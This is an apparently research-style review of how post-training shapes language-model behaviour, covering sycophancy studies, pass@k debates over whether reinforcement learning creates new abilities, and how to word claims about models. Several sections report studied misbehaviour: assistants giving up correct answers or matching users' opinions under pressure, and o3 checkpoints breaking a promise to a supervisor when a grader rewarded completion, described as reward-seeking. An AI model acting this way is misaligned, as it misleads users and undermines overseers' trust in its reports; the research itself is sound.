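The last possible explanation was hidden fine-tuning. Anthropic had a method for training a model to behave as if its prompt contained sample conversations with a polite assistant. If the supposed base models had been trained this way, their sycophancy would be unsurprising. Perez replied that the models in the paper had not been.

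So the two companies' base models may really have differed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) points to a middle position. It gave Perez's questions to the base versions of three open models, which sided with the user between 71% and 72% of the time. But these models are newer, and their pretraining text may include chatbot conversations, so the figures can't show what either company's models had learned by 2022.

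### A claim in the prompt and an objection in conversation

Yao and colleagues argue that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins: deferring to a claim in the prompt, and abandoning an answer when the user objects to it. They tested both on multiple-choice questions, using 13 checkpoints of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

To study deference, Yao and colleagues placed a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. Counting changed answers can mislead, because post-trained models usually start out more certain. Suppose an assistant gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.1, a ratio of eight to one. If the user's claim makes B four times as likely relative to that answer, the assistant's own answer is still twice as likely as B. A base model that starts with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 would switch to B under the same influence.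 They therefore measured the influence as the change in the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

By this measure, every base model already deferred, and how much it deferred depended on the speaker. A claim from a professor had more influence than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The team compared pairs of sources in each base model and its released assistant, making ten comparisons on each of four datasets. In 196 of 200 cases, the same source had more influence in both models. Post-training often increased the differences between sources but rarely reversed them. But much of the influence had little to do with trust, since a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

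The result was different when the user objected to a correct answer by replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." In most conditions, the base models abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers, and almost none of those they were most certain of. Every post-trained model abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. When the user also named another answer, several post-trained models abandoned nearly all of the answers they were most certain of. Llama 3.1's base model abandoned about half of its answers in that case, so base models resisted well only when the user offered no alternative.

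This distinction explains some of the conflicting findings, but not the original dispute, because Perez and nostalgebraist both tested claims in the prompt. It helps explain why Huang and Cai found strong capitulation in the base version of Olmo 3. Their 54-point effect came from users who stated the opposite verdict, which is closer to naming an alternative than to asking "Are you sure?". Huang and Cai also wrote the model's first verdict themselves, and a model may be more likely to reverse a verdict it did not generate.

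### Which stage of post-training adds the most

Many researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy, because it rewards responses that people like. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring sycophancy in three models after each training stage. The first test used mathematical and medical questions and counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disputed it. The second was Perez's opinion test. The third, on social sycophancy, scored responses to requests for personal advice by whether they validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise. All figures are percentages.

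| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Matching the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
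| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons. Social sycophancy rose mostly before preference training, and the SFT checkpoints scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models on every test. That percentage understates the effect of preference training, because it includes sycophancy that the base model already had. In Tülu 3, opinion matching rose by 19.9 points from the base model to the preference-trained one, and preference training contributed 7.2 of those points, more than a third.

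Olmo 3's tendency to match users' opinions rose most during reinforcement learning, which followed preference training. Developers associate reinforcement learning with checkable answers, but Olmo 3's also covered general chat, with another language model as judge. That judge may have favoured agreement, though nobody has tested this explanation.

The high base-model scores on the first test seem to contradict Yao and colleagues, who found that base models mostly kept their answers, but the tests differ. In Yang and colleagues' test, users gave arguments and cited sources, and the models wrote free answers that another model graded. Their test also had no neutral reply for comparison. Huang and Cai included one and found that an early checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B reversed its verdict 46% of the time even when the user applied no pressure. Some of what looks like sycophancy in a base model may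 therefore be inconsistency.

To find out why SFT mattered so much, Yang and colleagues looked for a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly the training data activated it. Examples from SFT and preference training scored about the same on average, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from SFT. This evidence is suggestive at best, since text can activate a direction without teaching the behaviour. The counts also don't reflect that preference training works by contrasting one response with another. In all three families, the better response in a pair scored higher on average than the worse one.

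Even if SFT adds most of the sycophancy, preference training may be the original source. Much SFT data consists of responses from commercial assistants that had already gone through preference training. A model trained to imitate these responses can pick up sycophancy that originated with another company's raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they could not test for this.

Assistants with similar total sycophancy can also respond very differently to the same question. In one of Huang and Cai's test items, someone puts peanuts in cookies meant for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user stated the opposite verdict, the probability that Hermes 3 would reverse its own rose from 0.12 to 0.94. For Meta's assistant, built from the same Llama 3.1 base, it rose only from 0.49 to 0.60. By contrast, Olmo 3's RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT, kept more of the base model's pattern. The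 base model's responses to pressure predicted between 33% and 94% of the remaining variation in which questions these models gave way on.

### How preference training can teach agreement

Preference training can have a large effect when the data come from the wrong pair of models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B on 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly. They then objected to its answers in 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." The model gave up 12% of its answers after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues had measured a rise of only 3.3 points for the same stage. The two tests used different questions and objections, so neither figure measures the stage's effect on sycophancy in general.

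The cause was not obvious from the data. Only 4% of the preference examples had more than one turn, and none showed an assistant abandoning a correct answer. The better responses were slightly less likely to agree with the user than the worse ones. But about half of the pairs matched a better response from Qwen3 32B with a worse one from Qwen3 0.6B, and in the same test the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller.

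Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT checkpoint on these pairs alone, and it gave up 35% of its answers. When they reversed the labels so that training favoured the small model's responses, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and responses, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference. SFT on the better responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did. DPO seems to move a model towards whatever distinguishes the favoured source from the other, including traits that no single response reveals.

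Across 15 pairs of source models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, so this correlation may partly reflect other differences between large and small models. Filtering out as many as 60,000 suspicious examples did not reduce sycophancy, although the same method had worked for another unwanted behaviour.

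Preference training does not always increase sycophancy. Tülu 3's developers drew responses from many models, and DPO slightly lowered the model's sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled it. The increase therefore depends on how the preference data is made and can't be attributed to preference training in general.

Human raters can introduce sycophancy more directly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the formula for the best solution under RLHF, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β). Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, agreeing earns a reward of 1, correcting the user earns 0.5, and β is 0.5. Training then raises the rate of agreement to about 40%. If the model had agreed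 only 1% of the time, the same rewards would raise the rate to less than 3%. On this account, preference training amplifies a tendency the model already had from earlier stages, and a small bias in the reward does little harm to a model that rarely agrees with false claims.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions to which a user had added a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made the output more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, so a reward model's overall effect depends on what users ask. The models that generated the responses were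 instructed to agree or to correct, so the share could differ for responses generated without such instructions.

The best-known case in a commercial product is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025, which made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering. OpenAI withdrew it within days. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI, which blamed post-training that gave too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked. The episode resembles a comparison of checkpoints, because the same product changed within a short time and changed back when OpenAI restored the earlier version. It is good evidence about what caused the increase in sycophancy, but it doesn't show where the earlier version's sycophancy came from, and outside researchers don't have the checkpoints they would need to find out.

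### The same attention heads before and after

The remaining step is to look inside the models. Chen, Ying and colleagues did this in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (September 2026), mainly with the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. They chose science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user suggested a wrong answer. They recorded each attention head's output without the suggestion, then put it in place of that head's output while the model processed the same question with the suggestion. If this moved the model back towards the correct answer, that head had been carrying the user's opinion or its consequences.

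Two groups of heads had strong effects. Heads in earlier layers carried the user's opinion to the point where the model was about to answer. Heads from layer 17 onwards retrieved the answer, and were equally active when the user gave no opinion. Restoring the outputs of four of the early heads cut the rate of sycophantic answers on these questions from 100% to 13.5%.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the base model. Seven of the ten strongest opinion-carrying heads were the same in both models, as were nine of the ten strongest answer-retrieving heads. Post-training had left the answer-retrieving heads almost unchanged but had strengthened existing opinion-carrying heads. The assistant's ten strongest opinion-carrying heads had more than twice the effect that the same heads had in the base model (0.116 against 0.051, on a scale where 1 means fully restoring the original answer).

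The team tested the base model with the bare statement "The answer is (B)" instead of a user's opinion, because a base model has no settled convention about who "I" and "you" are. The post-trained model received the same wording inside its chat template. The result therefore shows that the base model already had heads for taking up a claim from the prompt, which fits what Yao and colleagues found about deference. It does not show that the base model was trying to please anyone, and the template may account for some of the apparent amplification.

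When the user objected without naming an alternative, asking only "Are you sure?", just four of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Several of the others held the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. Chen and colleagues did not look for these heads in the base model, so it remains unknown whether post-training created this mechanism or strengthened an existing one.

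## Whether post-training brings out a behaviour or creates it

In the studies of sycophancy, post-training mostly strengthened tendencies that base models already had. Longer training could in principle change a model so much that the base model no longer explained what the assistant does. Reinforcement learning doesn't always need existing abilities, since it can produce a superhuman Go player from random weights. Researchers disagree about whether it creates new abilities in language models, and most of the dispute concerns mathematics, where a program can check each answer.

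### Success over many attempts

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. In an invented example, a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After tuning, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other.

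| Attempts | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, tuning seems to have added a great deal of ability. With 100 attempts, however, the base model solves nearly everything. This suggests that the base model could already do both problems, and that tuning made it reliable at one and useless at the other. The inference is reasonable when the base model's success rate is 5%, because a model that can't carry out the steps of a long calculation is unlikely to get it right once in twenty attempts.

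The inference gets weaker as p gets smaller. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Over 1,024 attempts, guessing has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A proof is much harder to guess, but a language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, so it would write out any proof given enough attempts. Counting that as having the ability would mean that training could never create a new ability.

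Training may also fail to raise a tiny probability. Under the penalised-reward formula, with β at 0.1, the probability of a correct answer could rise from 1 in 10,000 to 69%. But reinforcement learning uses only the answers it samples, and at first fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight would include that answer. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that rare correct solutions can disappear before training has sampled and rewarded them often enough.

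### The case that the base model sets the limit

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they compared Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning without prior SFT. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts.

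To check for lucky guesses, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and gave at least one sound argument for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, it gave sound reasoning for five of the six problems that the team could judge. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that success after an astronomically large number of attempts would prove nothing, and they rely on practical numbers, such as 128 or 1,024.

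They also found that the base models already gave reasonable probability to the trained models' reasoning, and concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". This conclusion covers reinforcement learning as developers then practised it, but not all post-training, because models that learned from a stronger model's answers did gain reasoning abilities beyond those of their base models.

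A smaller test in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports them. It used 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. With 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29, and its average success rate on a single sample was 23.5%. In the same paper, much of the improvement from short training came from learning the required answer format. Another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30% to 41% under a lenient marking scheme, which suggests some gain in reasoning too.

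These results concern what was already in the base model, whatever its source. Qwen 2.5's pretraining text included mathematics written by post-trained models, so its base model's abilities may not have come from human writing. For code, Yue and colleagues started from models that had already been post-trained. Their comparison therefore isolates the effect of reinforcement learning but doesn't test a base model.

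### How well the crossing holds up

The point where the base model overtakes the trained one can be an artifact of the test. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. With the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one model showed a statistically supported crossover, and none did after correcting for multiple tests.

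The token limit matters because a grader counts an unfinished answer as wrong, and the starting models tend to write longer answers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the trained model DeepScaleR left 12% of its answers unfinished, while its starting model left 31% unfinished. On the same 1,000 problems, there was no crossing at 8,000 tokens but a supported one at 32,000.

Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit. The two with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model, and DeepScaleR, one of the two, did so somewhere between 11 and 61 attempts. The results didn't support a loss for the two with 7 billion parameters. The starting models had already learned from DeepSeek R1's reasoning, so they weren't strictly base models. In a separate experiment that began from the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, all four versions trained with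 reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version trained with SFT stayed ahead throughout.

Crossings therefore occur, at least in small models. A crossing shows only that, over many attempts, the problems a model lost outweighed those it gained, not that training added nothing. In Yang's data, the losses came from the roughly 2% to 3% of problems that the starting model could solve but the trained model never solved. Other problems of similar difficulty became several times easier.

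The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. So the starting model's success rate did not explain what the trained model could do, even where the ability was already present. On problems like the second, trained models nearly always finished their answers but settled on the same wrong one, often the starting model's most common mistake. Even when given up to 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning, they still failed to solve most of these problems.

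How researchers average results can also change the conclusion. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) records which problems Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved before and after reinforcement learning, with 256 attempts at each. Across five benchmarks, the base model alone solved 13 problems and the trained model alone solved 17, a net gain of four. Averaging the benchmarks' percentages instead gives 6.3% for the base model and 5.4% for the trained one, which looks like a small net loss. This average weights every benchmark equally, although three have only 30 problems each and another has 500.

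### Evidence for new abilities

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that falling success over many attempts is a side effect of training too long on problems the model can already solve. It tracked problems that the base model had never solved, and a noticeable fraction became solvable during training. Some of these apparent gains could be due to chance. A problem with a success rate of one in a thousand has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and a 23% chance of being solved in the next 256, even without training.

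A second experiment in the same paper is harder to explain that way. The researchers sorted problems by how many of eight sampled answers were correct, then trained separate models on different groups. Training only on problems with no correct answers raised success over 256 attempts above the base model's level, while training on easier problems could lower it. Whether training expands or narrows the range of problems a model can solve therefore depends partly on the training problems, so results from one training setup can't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

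Reinforcement learning may also affect tasks that require several rounds of tool use differently from written mathematics. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the base model was slightly ahead on one group of such tasks with a single attempt, at 36% against 34%. With 64 attempts, the model trained by reinforcement learning led by 81% to 77%. Yue and colleagues found the reverse pattern. However, a four-point gap is small, and Yang's results are a reason to ask for a statistical test before relying on a change of lead in either direction.

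A model can also improve by learning when to use methods it already has. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work showing that base models already backtrack and check their answers, and that reasoning models mainly learn when to do so. It also cites a finding that starting an answer with a short cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen 3, recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning. The part of the gain that such a cue recovers clearly meets the earlier test for a latent behaviour.

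Training a model to choose better among strategies it already has can still make it worse at some problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats training as shifting probability between strategies that many problems share. It proves that, once the strategies have specialised, any update that raises single-attempt accuracy must make some problem harder. *Select and Improve* (2026) explored the same idea in experiments and found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use different strategies from the pretraining data for different problems. Improving the strategies themselves was sometimes less important than this selection.

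### Olmo 3 on school mathematics

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints on GSM8K. With 16 attempts per problem, every checkpoint solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once. On a single attempt, the base model was right 56% of the time and the final Think model 93%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the models differ in how reliably they succeed, and that the base model already has the underlying knowledge.

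The conclusion is convincing for this benchmark because the answers are numbers that a model would rarely guess, even in 16 attempts. The base model's ability is uneven, though. If it had a 56% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, it would almost never fail 16 times in a row, so the few percent it missed must include problems that it seldom or never solves.

The result also doesn't show that the ability came from ordinary web text, because Olmo 3's midtraining included synthetic mathematics and written-out reasoning. Testing the checkpoint from before midtraining with the same 16 attempts would show how much of the ability was already present. GSM8K is also easy by current standards, and the pattern may not hold for problems at the limit of what models can do.

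### Ciphers and chess

Studies of less familiar skills have had different results. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to learn new ciphers, whereas Donoway and colleagues (2025) found chess ability that a model had apparently learned from scratch. These findings are compatible, because the failure to learn a cipher shows only that a particular kind and amount of training was not enough. One genuine case of learning from scratch would show that post-training can create an ability.

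It is hard to show that post-training created a skill such as playing chess. Base models have probably been trained on many written chess games, and a model can fail a test of an ability that a better prompt would have brought out. A convincing demonstration would need a serious attempt to bring out the skill in the base model with worked examples, light training and repeated sampling.

Reasoning models sometimes write their working in strange and apparently nonsensical language. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found that this happens when reinforcement learning trains a behaviour that cannot be drawn out of the base model. If the finding holds widely, such language would be another reason to suspect that training has created a behaviour. Many abilities taught by SFT would not show this sign, because Koller also proves that SFT does not allow the language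 to drift without limit.

### Taking the grader's side

Counting successes over many attempts is much less useful for studying dispositions, because an investigator needs to know how often a behaviour occurs and what makes it more likely.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured how reward-seeking changed during reinforcement learning. Reward-seeking is a disposition to act on beliefs about what a grader will reward. It differs from reward hacking, which means scoring well by doing something the designers did not intend. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the example of a model that refrains from cheating only because it expects a grader to notice. That model is seeking reward, even though it behaves as its developers wanted.

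Because the two motives can produce the same behaviour, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed about the grader. They took checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which had no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of synthetic documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

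| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second set of tests makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at acting on anything in the documents. The team taught the models that the grader and another authority preferred opposite coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often. When the documents instead described conflicts between users, company leaders and European law, the results changed little over the run.

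The team also tested the method on versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that it had trained to please the grader, users or company leaders. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version had been trained to please. Training another version to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The size of the effect is still uncertain, partly because both sets of documents made broken promises much less common than before at the early checkpoint, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. The coding results may not apply to ordinary conversation, and the checkpoints are not the version of o3 that the public used. The comparison runs from early to late in reinforcement learning, so it shows that the disposition grew during that stage, but not whether the base model already had some of it.

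*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) was a first attempt to find the effect in an open model. It repeated the experiment with Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. This does not refute the o3 result, because Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including their training data. But it is a good reason not to describe reward-seeking as something that reinforcement learning always produces.

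### Why a trait can spread without being rewarded

A reward can increase a trait that it never mentions, if answers with the trait also tend to score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes between generations. For a trait that can be judged from the answer alone, the change after one training step is

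change in trait level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait gain more probability. Suppose 20% of answers are flattering, and one step makes them 1.2 times as likely on average and the others 0.95 times as likely. Flattering answers then make up 0.2 × 1.2 = 24% of the total. The covariance is 0.04, which matches the rise of four percentage points.

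If no possible answer shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait cannot spread. Any trait that grows this way therefore depends partly on the base model, but a language model gives most kinds of answer some probability, so the condition rules out very little. Soubki and colleagues also present the equation as a way to account for changes after they happen, and it does not predict which traits will spread.

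One experiment trained copies of a small post-trained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Some copies saw a suggested answer in each prompt, and all were rewarded only for answering correctly. Copies trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The tendency to follow suggestions barely changed in copies trained without suggestions, or with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

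Every version had the same starting model and reward, so the reliability of the suggestions determined whether the tendency grew. To follow them, the model only had to copy a letter from the prompt, so training is better described as strengthening an available shortcut than as creating a new disposition. Still, no one could have predicted from the starting model alone which versions would depend on that shortcut.

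Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. One such pressure may favour reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with further training because following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments, whereas a trick for one kind of puzzle helps only with that puzzle.

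Simpler mathematical models suggest that the starting point matters too. In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can begin as a rare kind of reasoning and still dominate if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training must be. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the traits a model has before heavy reinforcement learning influence which ones dominate afterwards. If real training works like this, a developer could reduce reward-seeking either by making it rarer beforehand or by changing the training environments.

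### What a share of compute can reveal

People often expect the base model to matter less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues say that leading companies are scaling it up "massively", but they give no figure for its share of training compute. Without the companies' records, outsiders have little basis for estimating the current share.

The share of compute used for post-training, even if known exactly, would be a poor measure of how far a model had moved from its base. Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate answers as well as to change weights, so longer answers use more compute without necessarily changing the model more. A group of answers that all receive the same score also uses compute, but the model learns nothing from it. A high share means that training had more opportunity to change the model, which is a reason to test the model again,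 but it doesn't show what changed.

The change in the weights can also be simple. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight models and seven training algorithms, and found that keeping only the main component of each change in the weights, a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, recovered more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. A large amount of training can therefore produce a simple change, though such a change can still have a large effect on behaviour. The finding concerns reasoning scores, not dispositions.

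More direct evidence comes from running the base model and later checkpoints on the same prompts and measuring how much their answers differ. The difference will depend on the prompts and on how many attempts each model gets. Olmo 3's base and Think models are almost equal on GSM8K with 16 attempts each, but far apart with only one.

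## How to word a claim about what language models are like

"Olmo 3 can solve school mathematics problems" is true of both the base and Think models if each gets many attempts at a problem, but much less true of the base model if it gets only one. The sentence doesn't specify the checkpoint or the number of attempts. Many claims about what language models are like omit such details, and some describe something other than what researchers tested.

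### Three claims about the wrong object

Training with rewards changes what a language model's probabilities mean. A base model's probability for a word estimates how likely a writer is to use it next, while an assistant's probability also depends on which answers earned rewards. People sometimes dismiss an assistant as "only a next-word predictor". The phrase fairly describes how developers train a base model, and assistants do generate text one token at a time, but it leaves out the effect of the rewards.

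The word "only" turns a description of the method into a claim about its limits. That doesn't follow, because accurate prediction can require skills such as calculation. We also can't tell from the method whether an assistant has preferences, since the coin-flip test found signs of them in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not in its base model. A more accurate claim would be: "This assistant generates text one token at a time. Its developer first trained it to predict text, then used rewards to change which answers it gives."

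"AI writing is dense and full of abstract nouns" is too broad, because people usually base such claims on chat products, and testing those alone can't establish how base models write. The Llama 3 base models wrote much more like people than their post-trained versions did, and assistants also differ from each other. The evidence supports a narrower claim: "When GPT-4o and the post-trained Llama 3 models continued English texts, they used more abstract nouns than the human writers did."

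The third claim is "the model says it has feelings". Assistants do write as if they had emotions. Marks and colleagues report that Claude models express distress when repeatedly asked for harmful content, and joy after finishing difficult programming tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards such language, and they think the model predicts what a person in the Assistant's position would express.

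Even so, the developer strongly influences what an assistant writes about itself. In a shorter account of the same work, Marks and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically. They write that a developer could also train an assistant to deny having emotions, to show whichever emotions users like best, or to give a stock reply that the question is unresolved. Another option they list is to interfere as little as possible, but the assistant would then probably imitate emotional language from its pretraining text, including text by earlier assistants.

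Developers could train the same base model into an assistant that describes its feelings or one that denies having any. A claim that fits the evidence would therefore name the character and its developer: "In these conversations, Claude, a character that Anthropic trained, described itself as distressed." This wording leaves open whether anything felt distress.

### Why unqualified plurals mislead

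"Language models are sycophantic" is what philosophers and psychologists call a generic statement. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) defines generics as present-tense generalisations without a quantifier such as "some" or "many". A generic's meaning is unclear because it doesn't specify how many members of the group it covers. For example, according to *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), "children like sweets" could refer to some, most or all children.

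Generic claims can also be true despite exceptions. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although male ducks don't, and people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" although most mosquitoes don't. The fact that the base version of Apertus 8B showed little sycophancy therefore doesn't refute "language models are sycophantic", and it is hard to say what evidence would.

Yet audiences tend to interpret generics broadly. Peters and colleagues cite experiments in which undergraduates took them to apply to almost every member of a group. So a speaker can defend "language models are sycophantic" with a few striking examples, while listeners apply it to nearly every model, including untested ones.

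Peters and colleagues tested this effect on 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each participant read 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine. The conclusions appeared as generics ("Statins reduce the risk…"), in the past tense ("Statins reduced the risk…") or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was.

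On average, past-tense conclusions were rated 0.36 points lower than generics on how widely they applied, and hedged ones 0.30 points lower. Past-tense conclusions were rated slightly more credible than generics (by 0.05 points), while hedged ones were rated 0.14 points less credible. These effects are modest, and an earlier study of laypeople had found no difference in breadth between generics and the past tense. The conclusions concerned people and medicines, so the result may not carry over exactly to statements about software.

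Specialists also read generics more narrowly than the public does. Psychologists' ratings of how widely generics apply were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 points lower. If machine-learning researchers are similar, one might write "language models hallucinate" as shorthand for a result about certain models and expect readers to supply the limits. Other researchers might supply them, but the public would be less likely to.

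The study also gave the questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which rated generics as applying even more widely than laypeople did. When asked how best to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. Chatbots often turn qualified claims into generics when they summarise research, according to earlier work that Peters and colleagues cite. A chatbot's summary could therefore present a qualified claim about one base model as a fact about language models in general.

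Peters and colleagues report this part of their results as a finding about "LLMs". In a footnote, they describe LLMs as the base models underneath chatbots, then say they will use "LLM" and "chatbot" interchangeably, as is common. But they tested two post-trained models through their public websites, and no base model. Holding 50 conversations with each product makes the averages for that product more reliable, but the sample still contains only two models. "ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated generics as applying more widely than laypeople did" would be just as clear and fit the evidence better.

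Some generics are fine. "Language models assign probabilities to text" needs no quantifier because assigning probabilities to text is part of what "language model" means. Generics are also short and easy to understand. They cause trouble when they are based on tests of only a few members of a category, particularly when the category includes both base models and assistants.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

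In the table, X stands for any behaviour, and the dates and percentages are invented.

| Evidence | Strongest wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Repeated tests of one product | "In May 2026, this product did X in 30% of our tests." |
| Tests of products from many developers | "Most of the assistants we tested in 2026 did X." |
| A base model and its post-trained version, each tested in both plain text and the chat format | "Post-training made X more common in this model." |
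| Checkpoints from every training stage of one model | "In this model, X increased most during SFT." |
| Copies of one model trained on data that differ in a single respect | "This difference in the data made X more common in this model." |
| A short prompt or light training that reliably brings X out of a base model | "X is latent in this base model." |
| Tests of base models with different architectures, data and developers | "Every base model we tested did X." |
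| A proof based on the training loss | "Any model that fits its training text this closely will do X, if the text has these properties." |
| An assistant's statements about itself | "When we asked, this assistant described itself as X." |

Peters and colleagues' results suggest how to make such sentences persuasive as well as accurate. Many participants disliked "might" because they found it uninformative, and one said that a claim worded that way didn't need a study at all. "GPT-4o used more abstract nouns than people did" is narrower and more informative than "language models might use more abstract nouns". If the result is uncertain, the writer can give the reason, such as a small number of prompts.

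A drawback of the past tense is that some participants thought it restricted a finding to the people in the study. A writer with evidence that a result extends further should therefore include that evidence, as in "GPT-4o did this, and so did both Llama assistants."

### What hangs on the wording

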